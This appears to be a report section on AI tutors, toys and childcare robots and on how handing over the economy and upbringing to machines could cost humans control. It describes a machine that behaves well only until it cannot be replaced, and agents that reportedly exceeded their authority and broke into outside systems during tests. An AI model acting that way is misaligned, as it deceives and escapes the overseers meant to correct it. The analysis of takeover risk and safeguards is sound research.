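| Google's LearnLM team and Eedi | 165 British secondary pupils | Several weeks of lessons | 5.5 percentage points more likely to solve the next topic's first problem |

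Bastani and colleagues, in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, gave some pupils an ordinary chatbot while they practised mathematics. Others got a tutor version with hints written by teachers and instructions not to give away the answers, and a third group had only their books and notes. The ordinary chatbot raised marks during practice by 48%, and the tutor version raised them by 127%. In a later exam without AI, pupils who had used the ordinary chatbot did 17% worse than those who had never had one, probably because they had used it to get answers. The tutor version largely prevented this harm, but pupils who had used it did no better in the exam than those who had practised without a chatbot.

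A machine that helps a child do better today can therefore leave her less able to manage alone. The same might be true of other skills, including those that school exams don't measure. For example, a robot that settles every quarrel between two brothers could make for a peaceful afternoon but leave the boys worse at settling quarrels themselves.

The Nigerian trial, *From Chalkboards to Chatbots*, is more encouraging. Pupils used Microsoft's Copilot to practise English in an after-school programme with teachers present. An effect of 0.23 standard deviations would move an average pupil from the 50th to about the 59th percentile. The researchers estimated that the gain from the whole programme equalled one and a half to two years of ordinary schooling, a figure that is large partly because pupils there usually learn little in a year. The comparison group had no after-school programme, so part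 of the benefit may have come from the extra lessons or the teachers.

Kestin and colleagues' study comes closest to showing a machine outperforming human teaching, because it compared their AI tutor with a well-taught class. However, Harvard students are already good at studying alone, and a class cannot give each of them individual attention. A human tutor would have been a tougher comparison. The British trial did compare the AI with human tutors, but people checked the AI's messages before pupils saw them. Although they sent about three-quarters with little or no editing, the trial does not show how well the AI would have taught unsupervised.

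None of the four trials involved young children, and all covered only subjects with clear right answers or established exams. They are much stronger evidence for using AI to teach fractions to a twelve-year-old than for using it to teach a three-year-old to talk.

### Toys and robots on sale in 2026

Companies sell machines for much younger children than those in the tutoring trials. In November 2025 the consumer group U.S. PIRG Education Fund tested several AI toys for its annual report *Trouble in Toyland*. A teddy bear called Kumma, which ran on an OpenAI model, explained how to light matches and discussed sexual fetishes. The toys' safeguards tended to weaken as conversations got longer. The manufacturer, FoloToy, withdrew the bear and soon resumed sales with changes. Adults steered the conversations, so the test does not measure how often children hear such responses.

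Toys can also fail children without saying anything shocking. Researchers at the University of Cambridge watched 14 young children play with Gabbo, a talking soft toy. When a three-year-old said he was sad, the toy misheard, replied that it was a happy little bot and tried to keep the fun going. The Sharkeys predicted this kind of mistake in 2010, though better speech recognition could prevent this one. In January 2026, Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that reviews children's media, advised parents not to give AI toys to children aged five and under.

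In China, companies sell products that do more of a parent's work. China Daily's *AI unlocks new future in parenting behavior* (2026) describes a Shanghai technology fair in October with more than 400 brands. The products included a milk warmer that adjusts to the bottle and the weather, plush toys with built-in language models, and AiMe, a companion robot for children aged three to eight that went on sale in August. AiMe recognises what it sees, follows movement and offers music and role play. A marketing manager at TCL, the electronics company behind it, said the aim was to relieve exhausted parents by "providing quality companionship". Its makers also say it helps to form good habits and character, but these take years to develop, so a robot launched in August could not have shown this effect by October.

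The machine most like a nanny in shape is still far from able to do the job. In October 2026 the electric-car company Faraday Future showed an $89,000 humanoid robot in a Brooklyn park, where it walked, danced with visitors and sang to children. IBTimes UK's *An $89K AI Robot Is Learning to Interact With Humans in NYC* reports that the company hopes it might one day work as a babysitter, teacher or companion. In the park, the company's chief technology officer, Hong Rao, was steering it with a small remote control. Singing to a child in a park also doesn't involve most of what makes babysitting hard, such as lifting, bathing and noticing that something is wrong.

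Having a parent control the robot would not fully solve the problem. Evers and Farisco argue in *Robotic Childcare* that if children need bodily contact with their carers, a parent who is present only through a robot is ethically close to an absent one.

### What the law requires

Lawmakers have started to regulate these products, mainly by controlling what they say and what data they collect:

- **California** has required operators of companion chatbots since January 2026 to tell users they know to be minors that they are talking to an AI. At least every three hours, the chatbot must remind them of this and suggest a break. Operators must also take steps to keep it from producing sexual images for minors or encouraging them to have sex. In 2025 the governor vetoed a stricter bill that would have kept many companion chatbots away from minors altogether.
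- **United States federal law** protects the data of children under 13. Companies have had to follow tighter rules since April 2026, which count voiceprints as personal information and require a parent's separate consent for most sharing with third parties.
- **The European Union** has banned AI systems since February 2025 that exploit a person's age to distort their behaviour in ways likely to cause significant harm. A new toy safety law will make manufacturers consider risks to children's mental health, but it does not apply until August 2030.
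- **China** has barred companies since July 2026 from offering minors virtual relatives or partners. Other humanlike services need a guardian's consent for children under 14.

The Chinese rule is the most relevant to machine parents because it restricts the relationship between child and machine. None of these laws requires a company to show that its product is good for a child's development, so a toy could satisfy the rules on content and privacy even if a toddler spent most of the day talking to it.

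### Parents' doubts and Suskind's case

Parents largely decide whether their children use these machines, and they seem torn. *Understanding Parents' Complex Views of AI for Children's Pretend Play* (Oh, Namvarpour and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with ten American parents of children aged 4 to 15. The parents liked and feared the same features. An AI that can play any character might help a shy child join in, or help a tired parent think of the next part of a story. It might also take over the story, so that the child stops inventing one. Parents also worried that children would become emotionally attached to the AI and spend less time with people, and that they themselves would be unable to manage another device. Ten interviews can't show how common these views are, but they suggest that a safety filter alone would not win parents over.

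Dana Suskind, a surgeon at the University of Chicago who gives deaf children cochlear implants, argues that early childhood should remain in human hands. She noticed that some of her patients learned to understand speech easily after the operation while others struggled, and research led her to conclude that conversation with carers made much of the difference. WXXI News' *The Trojan Teddy Bear* sets out the argument of her book *Human Raised*:

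1. Young children's brains develop through exchanges with the people who care for them.
2. AI can open the social gate in a way that television cannot, so it may shape those brains directly.
3. Companies design AI for their own purposes, such as holding a child's attention.
4. Human relationships include misunderstandings and quarrels that people then repair, which teaches children resilience. An endlessly patient and agreeable machine gives them little practice.
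5. Nobody knows the long-term effects, and the youngest children have the most to lose.

Suskind accepts AI that saves parents time, monitors development or helps teachers. She objects to AI that replaces human interaction, especially in a child's first years. She compares such AI to fruit snacks, which can make real fruit taste less sweet.

The Bucharest results fit the first and last of these steps, and the verb-learning experiment makes the second plausible. The fourth is reasonable but largely untested, and developers could perhaps build a machine that disagrees with a child and makes up with her afterwards. Suskind's claim that "no algorithm, however sophisticated, can match" human exchanges goes beyond what experiments have shown so far.

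Suskind also recalls the chemist Justus von Liebig, who invented one of the first infant formulas in the nineteenth century. A French doctor gave it to four newborns, and all four died within days. The story is a good reason to test substitutes before babies depend on them, but it is weaker evidence that no substitute will ever work, since later formulas have safely fed enormous numbers of babies whose mothers could not or did not breastfeed.

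### Where human care is scarce

For some children, the alternative to a machine is very little care. Suskind founded a research centre because many children don't get the conversation they need, and the institutions in Bucharest had one carer for a dozen children. A machine that talked to each of these children for an hour a day might help them even if it were much worse than a parent. The Nigerian trial suggests that a machine can help older pupils with their English.

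The Sharkeys fear that officials would buy robots in place of staff. This is a serious objection, but a trial could guard against it by keeping every member of staff. Researchers could give the machines to a random half of the children and measure every child's language and attachment for several years. If half of the children would form secure attachments without the machine, the trial would need nearly 400 children in each group to detect a rise to 60%.

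Such a trial would test machines only as an addition to human care. Researchers could hardly justify taking babies from adequate parents at random to test machines as a replacement, so evidence about childhoods spent mostly with machines will probably come from families who have already chosen to raise their children that way.

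## How handing over the economy and upbringing could cost humans control

A family that let a machine raise its children, or a company that let a machine run its business, would be deciding only for itself. But if enough families and companies did this, people could end up with little say over their own future, even if nobody wanted that.

Humans could lose control in two ways. Machines with aims of their own could use the positions people gave them to take control, or people could lose a little influence with each job they handed over, even if every machine followed its instructions. Making machines obedient would prevent the first but might speed up the second, because people hand over more work to machines they trust.

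### Machines that take control

A takeover by machines would start with a failure of alignment, the match between what an AI system pursues and what the people it serves want. Suppose a machine manages a country's ports, banks and power grid, and its training accidentally taught it to value growth above everything else. It has a reason to behave well while officials can still replace it, because its replacement might pursue something else, but it loses that reason once the country cannot function without it.

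Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) say in *Gradual Disempowerment* that most work on how AI could lead to a catastrophe for humanity deals with sudden takeovers or deliberate misuse. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that AI agents had exceeded their authority and broken into outside organisations' systems during tests. These incidents are evidence that agents can act against their operators' wishes, but much weaker evidence that they would try to keep power.

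Automation could also make it easier to seize power. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto and one of Kulveit's co-authors, told 80,000 Hours that the leader of a coup today has to persuade a lot of soldiers, and that other people can phone soldiers they know to find out who is in charge. If a few people controlled a robot army, they wouldn't need to persuade any soldiers, and nobody could check their claim to be in charge. The same would presumably be true of a machine that controlled the robots.

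Duvenaud thinks the two routes will probably combine. In the scenario he considers most likely, people gradually lose touch with their governments and armies, and then someone or something takes over quickly.

### Obedient machines and lost influence

People control companies and governments partly through deliberate acts such as voting, striking and boycotting. Kulveit and colleagues think it matters more that companies and governments need people, which gives people a less visible kind of control. Duvenaud says being needed limits how bad people's lives can get. Wages have made up about 60% of American national output for over a century, and consumer spending is now about 70%. A woman can buy a coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas want her money, and she has money because somebody wants her work.

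Competition could end this dependence even if everybody involved liked people. Suppose two battery makers start at the same size. One keeps its human managers and grows 5% a year, while the other replaces them with faster machines and grows 15%. After 20 years the first company is 2.7 times its original size, but it makes only 14% of the two companies' combined sales. Its managers may be richer than ever, but they decide a much smaller share of what happens.

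Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, people can no longer meet their basic needs, for example because machines outbid them for land and energy.

Several other pressures also favor replacing people with machines. Employers pay taxes on human workers and must follow safety rules for them, but few such rules apply to AI. Students and companies stop investing in skills they expect machines to take over, so machines take over sooner. Reputation could matter too. Duvenaud expects that putting a human surgeon in charge of an operation will one day seem as irresponsible as letting a child do it.

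### A battery company without people

Slate Star Codex's *Ascended Economy?*, a 2016 essay by the blogger Scott Alexander, follows this process through one company that makes batteries for electric cars. The people involved all have reasons of their own for taking part, and something else replaces each of them:

| Person | Reason for taking part | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Inventor | Believes that technology improves people's lives | A program that designs batteries |
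| Workers | Want to support their families | Robots |
| Chief executive | Wants a big yacht | A program that runs the business |
| Shareholders | Are saving for retirement | An investment fund run by a program |
| Customer | Drives her child to soccer practice | Trucks that carry raw materials |

The company could make all these changes to increase its profits, without any machine disobeying anyone. But it would no longer have an inventor who could object to a dangerous design, or workers who could go on strike. Once the last customer has gone, the company serves no human purpose. If every company did the same, the economy could go on building mines, railways and even spacecraft that did nobody any good.

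Alexander thinks a group of companies that serve only one another could form only by accident, because nobody has a reason to pay for one. He argues that the first companies have to sell to people, and later ones have to sell either to people or to companies that do.

Alexander's example is a company that turns steel into mining robots and another that turns the robots' ore into steel. If each robot takes 10 tonnes of steel to build and digs up enough ore for 15 tonnes before it wears out, the companies can replace it and have 5 tonnes left over for more robots. The number of robots then grows by 50% each generation. After ten generations there are about 58 robots for each original one, and the companies haven't sold anything to a person. Alexander does not know whether a whole economy could work like this.

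The AI researchers Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell explain why companies might form such loops on purpose. In their 2023 account, which Kulveit and colleagues quote, companies first automate their own work to become faster, then prefer to trade with other fully automated companies because those deals also go through faster. If a human-run supplier takes two days to approve an order and an automated one takes a second, the automated one gets the business. Eventually the automated companies supply one another with everything they need, forming what Critch and Russell call a "production web", and then have no commercial reason to protect people.

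This largely answers Alexander's doubt, since a closed loop can form without anyone wanting one. It doesn't show how likely the outcome is. Critch later estimated a 50% chance that humanity gradually gives up control to AI and dies out as a result, but that is a personal judgment.

Even without a closed loop, a company could be so many steps removed from human customers that it hardly serves them, because small mismatches build up along the way. If each of 100 companies in a chain passed on 98% of the purpose it received, only about 13% of the original would be left at the end, though real purposes don't shrink this neatly.

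Alexander doesn't expect an economy like this, because he thinks a superintelligent machine would probably emerge from a laboratory before anyone had time to build an economy around such machines.

### Governments that no longer need their people

Governments need people to pay taxes, staff offices and fight wars. Duvenaud cites an argument by the political scientist Allan Dafoe that Prussia began educating ordinary people in the 1700s because armies with muskets needed educated soldiers. The elite disliked the idea but had to compete with other countries. If Dafoe is right, robot soldiers and machine workers could remove rulers' reason to invest in their people.

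In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, Carvalho (2025) explores an unlikely but catastrophic scenario in which the rich and powerful no longer have a use for public education and start to undo it. They would also have little reason to support a basic income for people who had lost their jobs.

Countries that live off oil offer some evidence. Kulveit and colleagues note that governments with large oil revenues depend less on their citizens and can become less responsive to them. Duvenaud contrasts Saudi Arabia, where people have little political freedom, with Norway, which shares its oil wealth through a strong democratic government. Norway shows that a government can keep serving people whose taxes it doesn't need, but it still needs them as soldiers, nurses and officials, so it isn't a full test of how a government would treat people it didn't need at all.

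Machines could also make governments harder to resist. Human police officers and soldiers sometimes refuse to fire on a crowd, and a government has to take that possibility into account. It would not have to if it replaced them with machines that always obeyed.

A basic income would replace lost wages, but Imas fears it would leave people dependent on whoever is in office. Duvenaud expects many people to become full-time activists, because campaigning for a larger payment would be their only way to get richer. He thinks governments would find so much protest unmanageable and restrict it. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed him, doubts that competition between countries would be strong enough to make governments restrict protest.

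Theory does not settle the matter either. Duvenaud describes research arguing that military competition limits what states can spend on their citizens' welfare, and a reply with a model in which two rival powers still spend a lot on it.

### Culture made by and for machines

Machines could also make it harder for voters to know what their interests are, and so to defend them. Kulveit and colleagues treat customs and ideas as spreading from person to person, sometimes helping people and sometimes harming them. Until now, the spread of very harmful ideas has been limited because communities that adopted them tended to fail, but an idea that spreads among machines doesn't depend on people surviving.

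An early and fairly harmless example is Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it online, and the posts became training data for later models. Other companies' models could then imitate Sydney after a few lines of prompting. People still did most of the spreading.

People may also defend machines against the companies that make them. When OpenAI tried to retire its GPT-4o model in 2025, so many users had formed close relationships with it that the company backed down. Duvenaud thinks this shows how people could come to demand resources and rights for AI systems. He doesn't count the episode itself as disempowerment, since the users got what they wanted.

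The researcher Tom Davidson objects that culture will keep serving people as long as they have money to spend on it. Duvenaud accepts there would be a market for human culture, but fears it would be tiny compared with what machines made for one another. If Davidson is right, people's cultural influence depends largely on their economic influence, so they could protect much of it by protecting their incomes.

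### What upbringing adds

Kulveit and colleagues focus on the economy, culture and the state. A natural inference is that their argument also applies to upbringing, because people can take decisions back from machines only if they want to and know how, and childhood affects both.

Whoever sets the aims of machine carers would shape the next generation's values. Duvenaud argues that people will fight over the written principles and standing instructions that guide AI systems, and that politicians might win votes by promising to add a line favouring a particular group. He was talking about AI in general, so applying this to carers is an inference. Parents already shape their children's values, but each couple affects only a few children. If ten million children had the same model of carer, one update could change all their upbringings at once. Human parents also make different mistakes, so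 other people can notice and correct them, whereas a mistake in a shared setting would affect every child.

People raised by machines might not want to take decisions back from them. Jedlička argues that some might find life with machines normal and defend it politically. Others might feel that their carers had restricted their freedom and rebel, as people often do when they think someone is taking away a choice. One could further infer that the machines' maker could influence which of these happened, since a child who was steered gently enough would have little to rebel against.

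People might also lose the skills needed to supervise machines. Carvalho argues that competition with AI could lead people to learn fewer skills and leave them with fewer successful people to learn from. His argument isn't about oversight, but oversight also depends on skills, such as questioning an economic forecast or recognising that a quiet baby is ill. If people stopped raising children in 2040, almost everyone who had ever done it would be over 80 by 2100.

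These effects would make a loss of control harder to reverse. Voters can usually remember what they had before a bad economic decision and want it back, but people raised by machines might have nothing to compare their childhood with. A machine with aims of its own would benefit, because the people who could switch it off would have trusted it, or one like it, since birth.

Competition puts less pressure on families than on companies. A company that keeps slow human managers can go bankrupt, while parents who raise their own children face no such threat. Parents could feel indirect pressure if machine-raised children did much better at school, or if employers expected longer hours. In an economy that no longer needed workers, even that pressure would be weak, and many parents would probably want to raise their children themselves. Upbringing also takes decades to change a society. Handing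 it over therefore seems less likely than handing over the economy to start a loss of control, but more likely to make one permanent.

### Could people see it coming and stop it?

If AI systems were aligned with their users, they could warn people about all this. Duvenaud calls this the biggest reason for hope, but he doubts that good advice would be enough. Suppose two rival countries each choose whether to keep humans in charge of important decisions. The numbers show how well one country does:

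| | Rival keeps humans in charge | Rival doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Keep humans in charge | 3 | 1 |
| Hand over to machines | 4 | 2 |

Handing over gives a country one more point than keeping humans in charge, whatever its rival does. An honest adviser that cared only about its own country would recommend it, and if both countries followed that advice, each would get 2 points instead of 3. Advisers could solve this problem by helping the countries make a binding agreement. If the agreement set a penalty of 2 points for handing over, each country would do better to keep humans in charge, whatever its rival did.

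People might also lack honest advisers. Duvenaud expects governments to keep fully capable systems for themselves and forbid other people's systems from helping to organise effective opposition. And people may ignore warnings. In a 2023 Pew survey that Carvalho cites, 62% of respondents expected AI to have a major effect on workers over the next twenty years, but only 28% expected it to affect their own jobs that much.

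Another hope is that people would keep legal control because they would own the machines and elect the governments. Duvenaud replies that English aristocrats owned the land and had political connections before the Industrial Revolution, yet most of the new wealth went to other people. British monarchs kept their throne while Parliament gradually took over the decisions. He admits he has no decisive argument that owners would lose their share this time. Legal control would probably protect people for a good while, especially if courts and police still relied on humans, but it would protect them less once owners and ministers could no longer understand the decisions they were approving.

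Jedlička, writing in August 2026, objects that such scenarios lack a convincing account of how society would react. They describe plenty of feedback that makes things worse but hardly any that corrects the problem, so people watch the catastrophe without organising against it. In reality people often organise, as English textile workers did when they smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and American screenwriters did when they demanded limits on AI in 2023. Many of the workers now at risk are skilled professionals, who may be better able to organise than the textile workers were. Countries also have very different laws and institutions, so they are unlikely to hand over control at the same speed. Fear of advanced AI could also change how it is developed before it arrives, a possibility that Jedlička calls a "social singularity".

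This is a good reason to doubt a smooth, worldwide decline, but a weaker reason to think people would keep control. Kulveit and colleagues briefly discuss resistance, and Duvenaud describes a conflict involving mass protest and repression. Jedlička acknowledges that machine-breaking often had little lasting effect, and that a failed uprising can strengthen the existing order. Strikes work because employers need the strikers, so resistance would be most effective early on, before most people had much reason to resist.

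Some people might not mind losing control. Wiblin points out that if AI systems can suffer, someone might prefer machine rule to a world in which humans exploit them for ever. Duvenaud answers that competition favours whatever grows fastest, which need not be kind to anyone, including other machines. He estimates a 70–80% chance that almost everything he values will be gone by 2100. If he valued any thriving civilisation, human or not, his estimate would fall to 5–10%. Much of his pessimism therefore depends on what he values, and he says his intuitions about whether competition will win are weak.

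### Safeguards and what they would need

To prevent a takeover, developers could test whether a machine shares the aims of the people it serves before giving it authority over anything important. These tests would have to distinguish a machine that shares those aims from one that behaves well only while it can still be replaced. People would also have to remain able to run power grids, hospitals and homes without the machine, or switching it off would do too much harm.

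Testing individual machines would not stop people from gradually losing influence. Kulveit and colleagues say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to prevent that loss, but they suggest several partial measures. One is to track how much influence people still have, for example through the share of major company decisions that AI systems make or the amount of money they spend unsupervised. These metrics would need to be hard to misread or manipulate. Duvenaud warns that if a law guaranteed humans a share of national income, partly human machines might claim to be human to get it.

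Better forecasts could give people more time to act. Duvenaud and others are training a language model only on text from before about 1930, to see how well it can predict later events. They could then use the same methods with a current model to forecast the effects of different policies. The old texts would have to contain no later information, which has been hard to ensure, and politicians would have to trust the forecasts enough to accept short-term drawbacks.

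Governments could also require human approval for important decisions, limit what AI systems may own, or tax AI profits to pay for human participation. Kulveit and colleagues expect such rules to work mainly as stopgaps, because companies will try harder to get round a rule the more money it costs them. The people giving approval would need the time and knowledge to say no. Other countries would need similar rules, or the countries whose people had the least influence might end up with the most powerful economies.

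Carvalho considers competition policy critical, since a few AI companies might otherwise control much of the world's economy. Such a policy would need governments willing to restrain companies they also rely on for national security.

People could have AI representatives that bargain and campaign for them. The representatives would have to be loyal to their users, and Duvenaud thinks this may require people to own the systems and run them on their own machines. But a freely available system might help someone make a biological weapon. Duvenaud says he would be much less worried if developers could block that kind of use without giving governments control over everything else.

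Upbringing would need its own safeguards, and the ones here are inferred from the same argument. Makers could publish the aims of their machine carers, and regulators could stop any one company's settings from being used to raise most of a country's children. Enough families would also have to keep raising their own children to preserve the skills and let others compare their childhoods with ones spent in human care. That would require giving parents enough time and money.

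Countries could agree to keep humans in charge and build an AI system to enforce the agreement. 80,000 Hours discusses a version in which every party could inspect the system for hidden loyalties before giving it military power. Nobody can yet inspect an AI system that thoroughly. People would also have to reach the agreement while they still had enough influence to shape it. They would need to get the terms right, because a system that nobody could overrule would enforce any mistakes in them.
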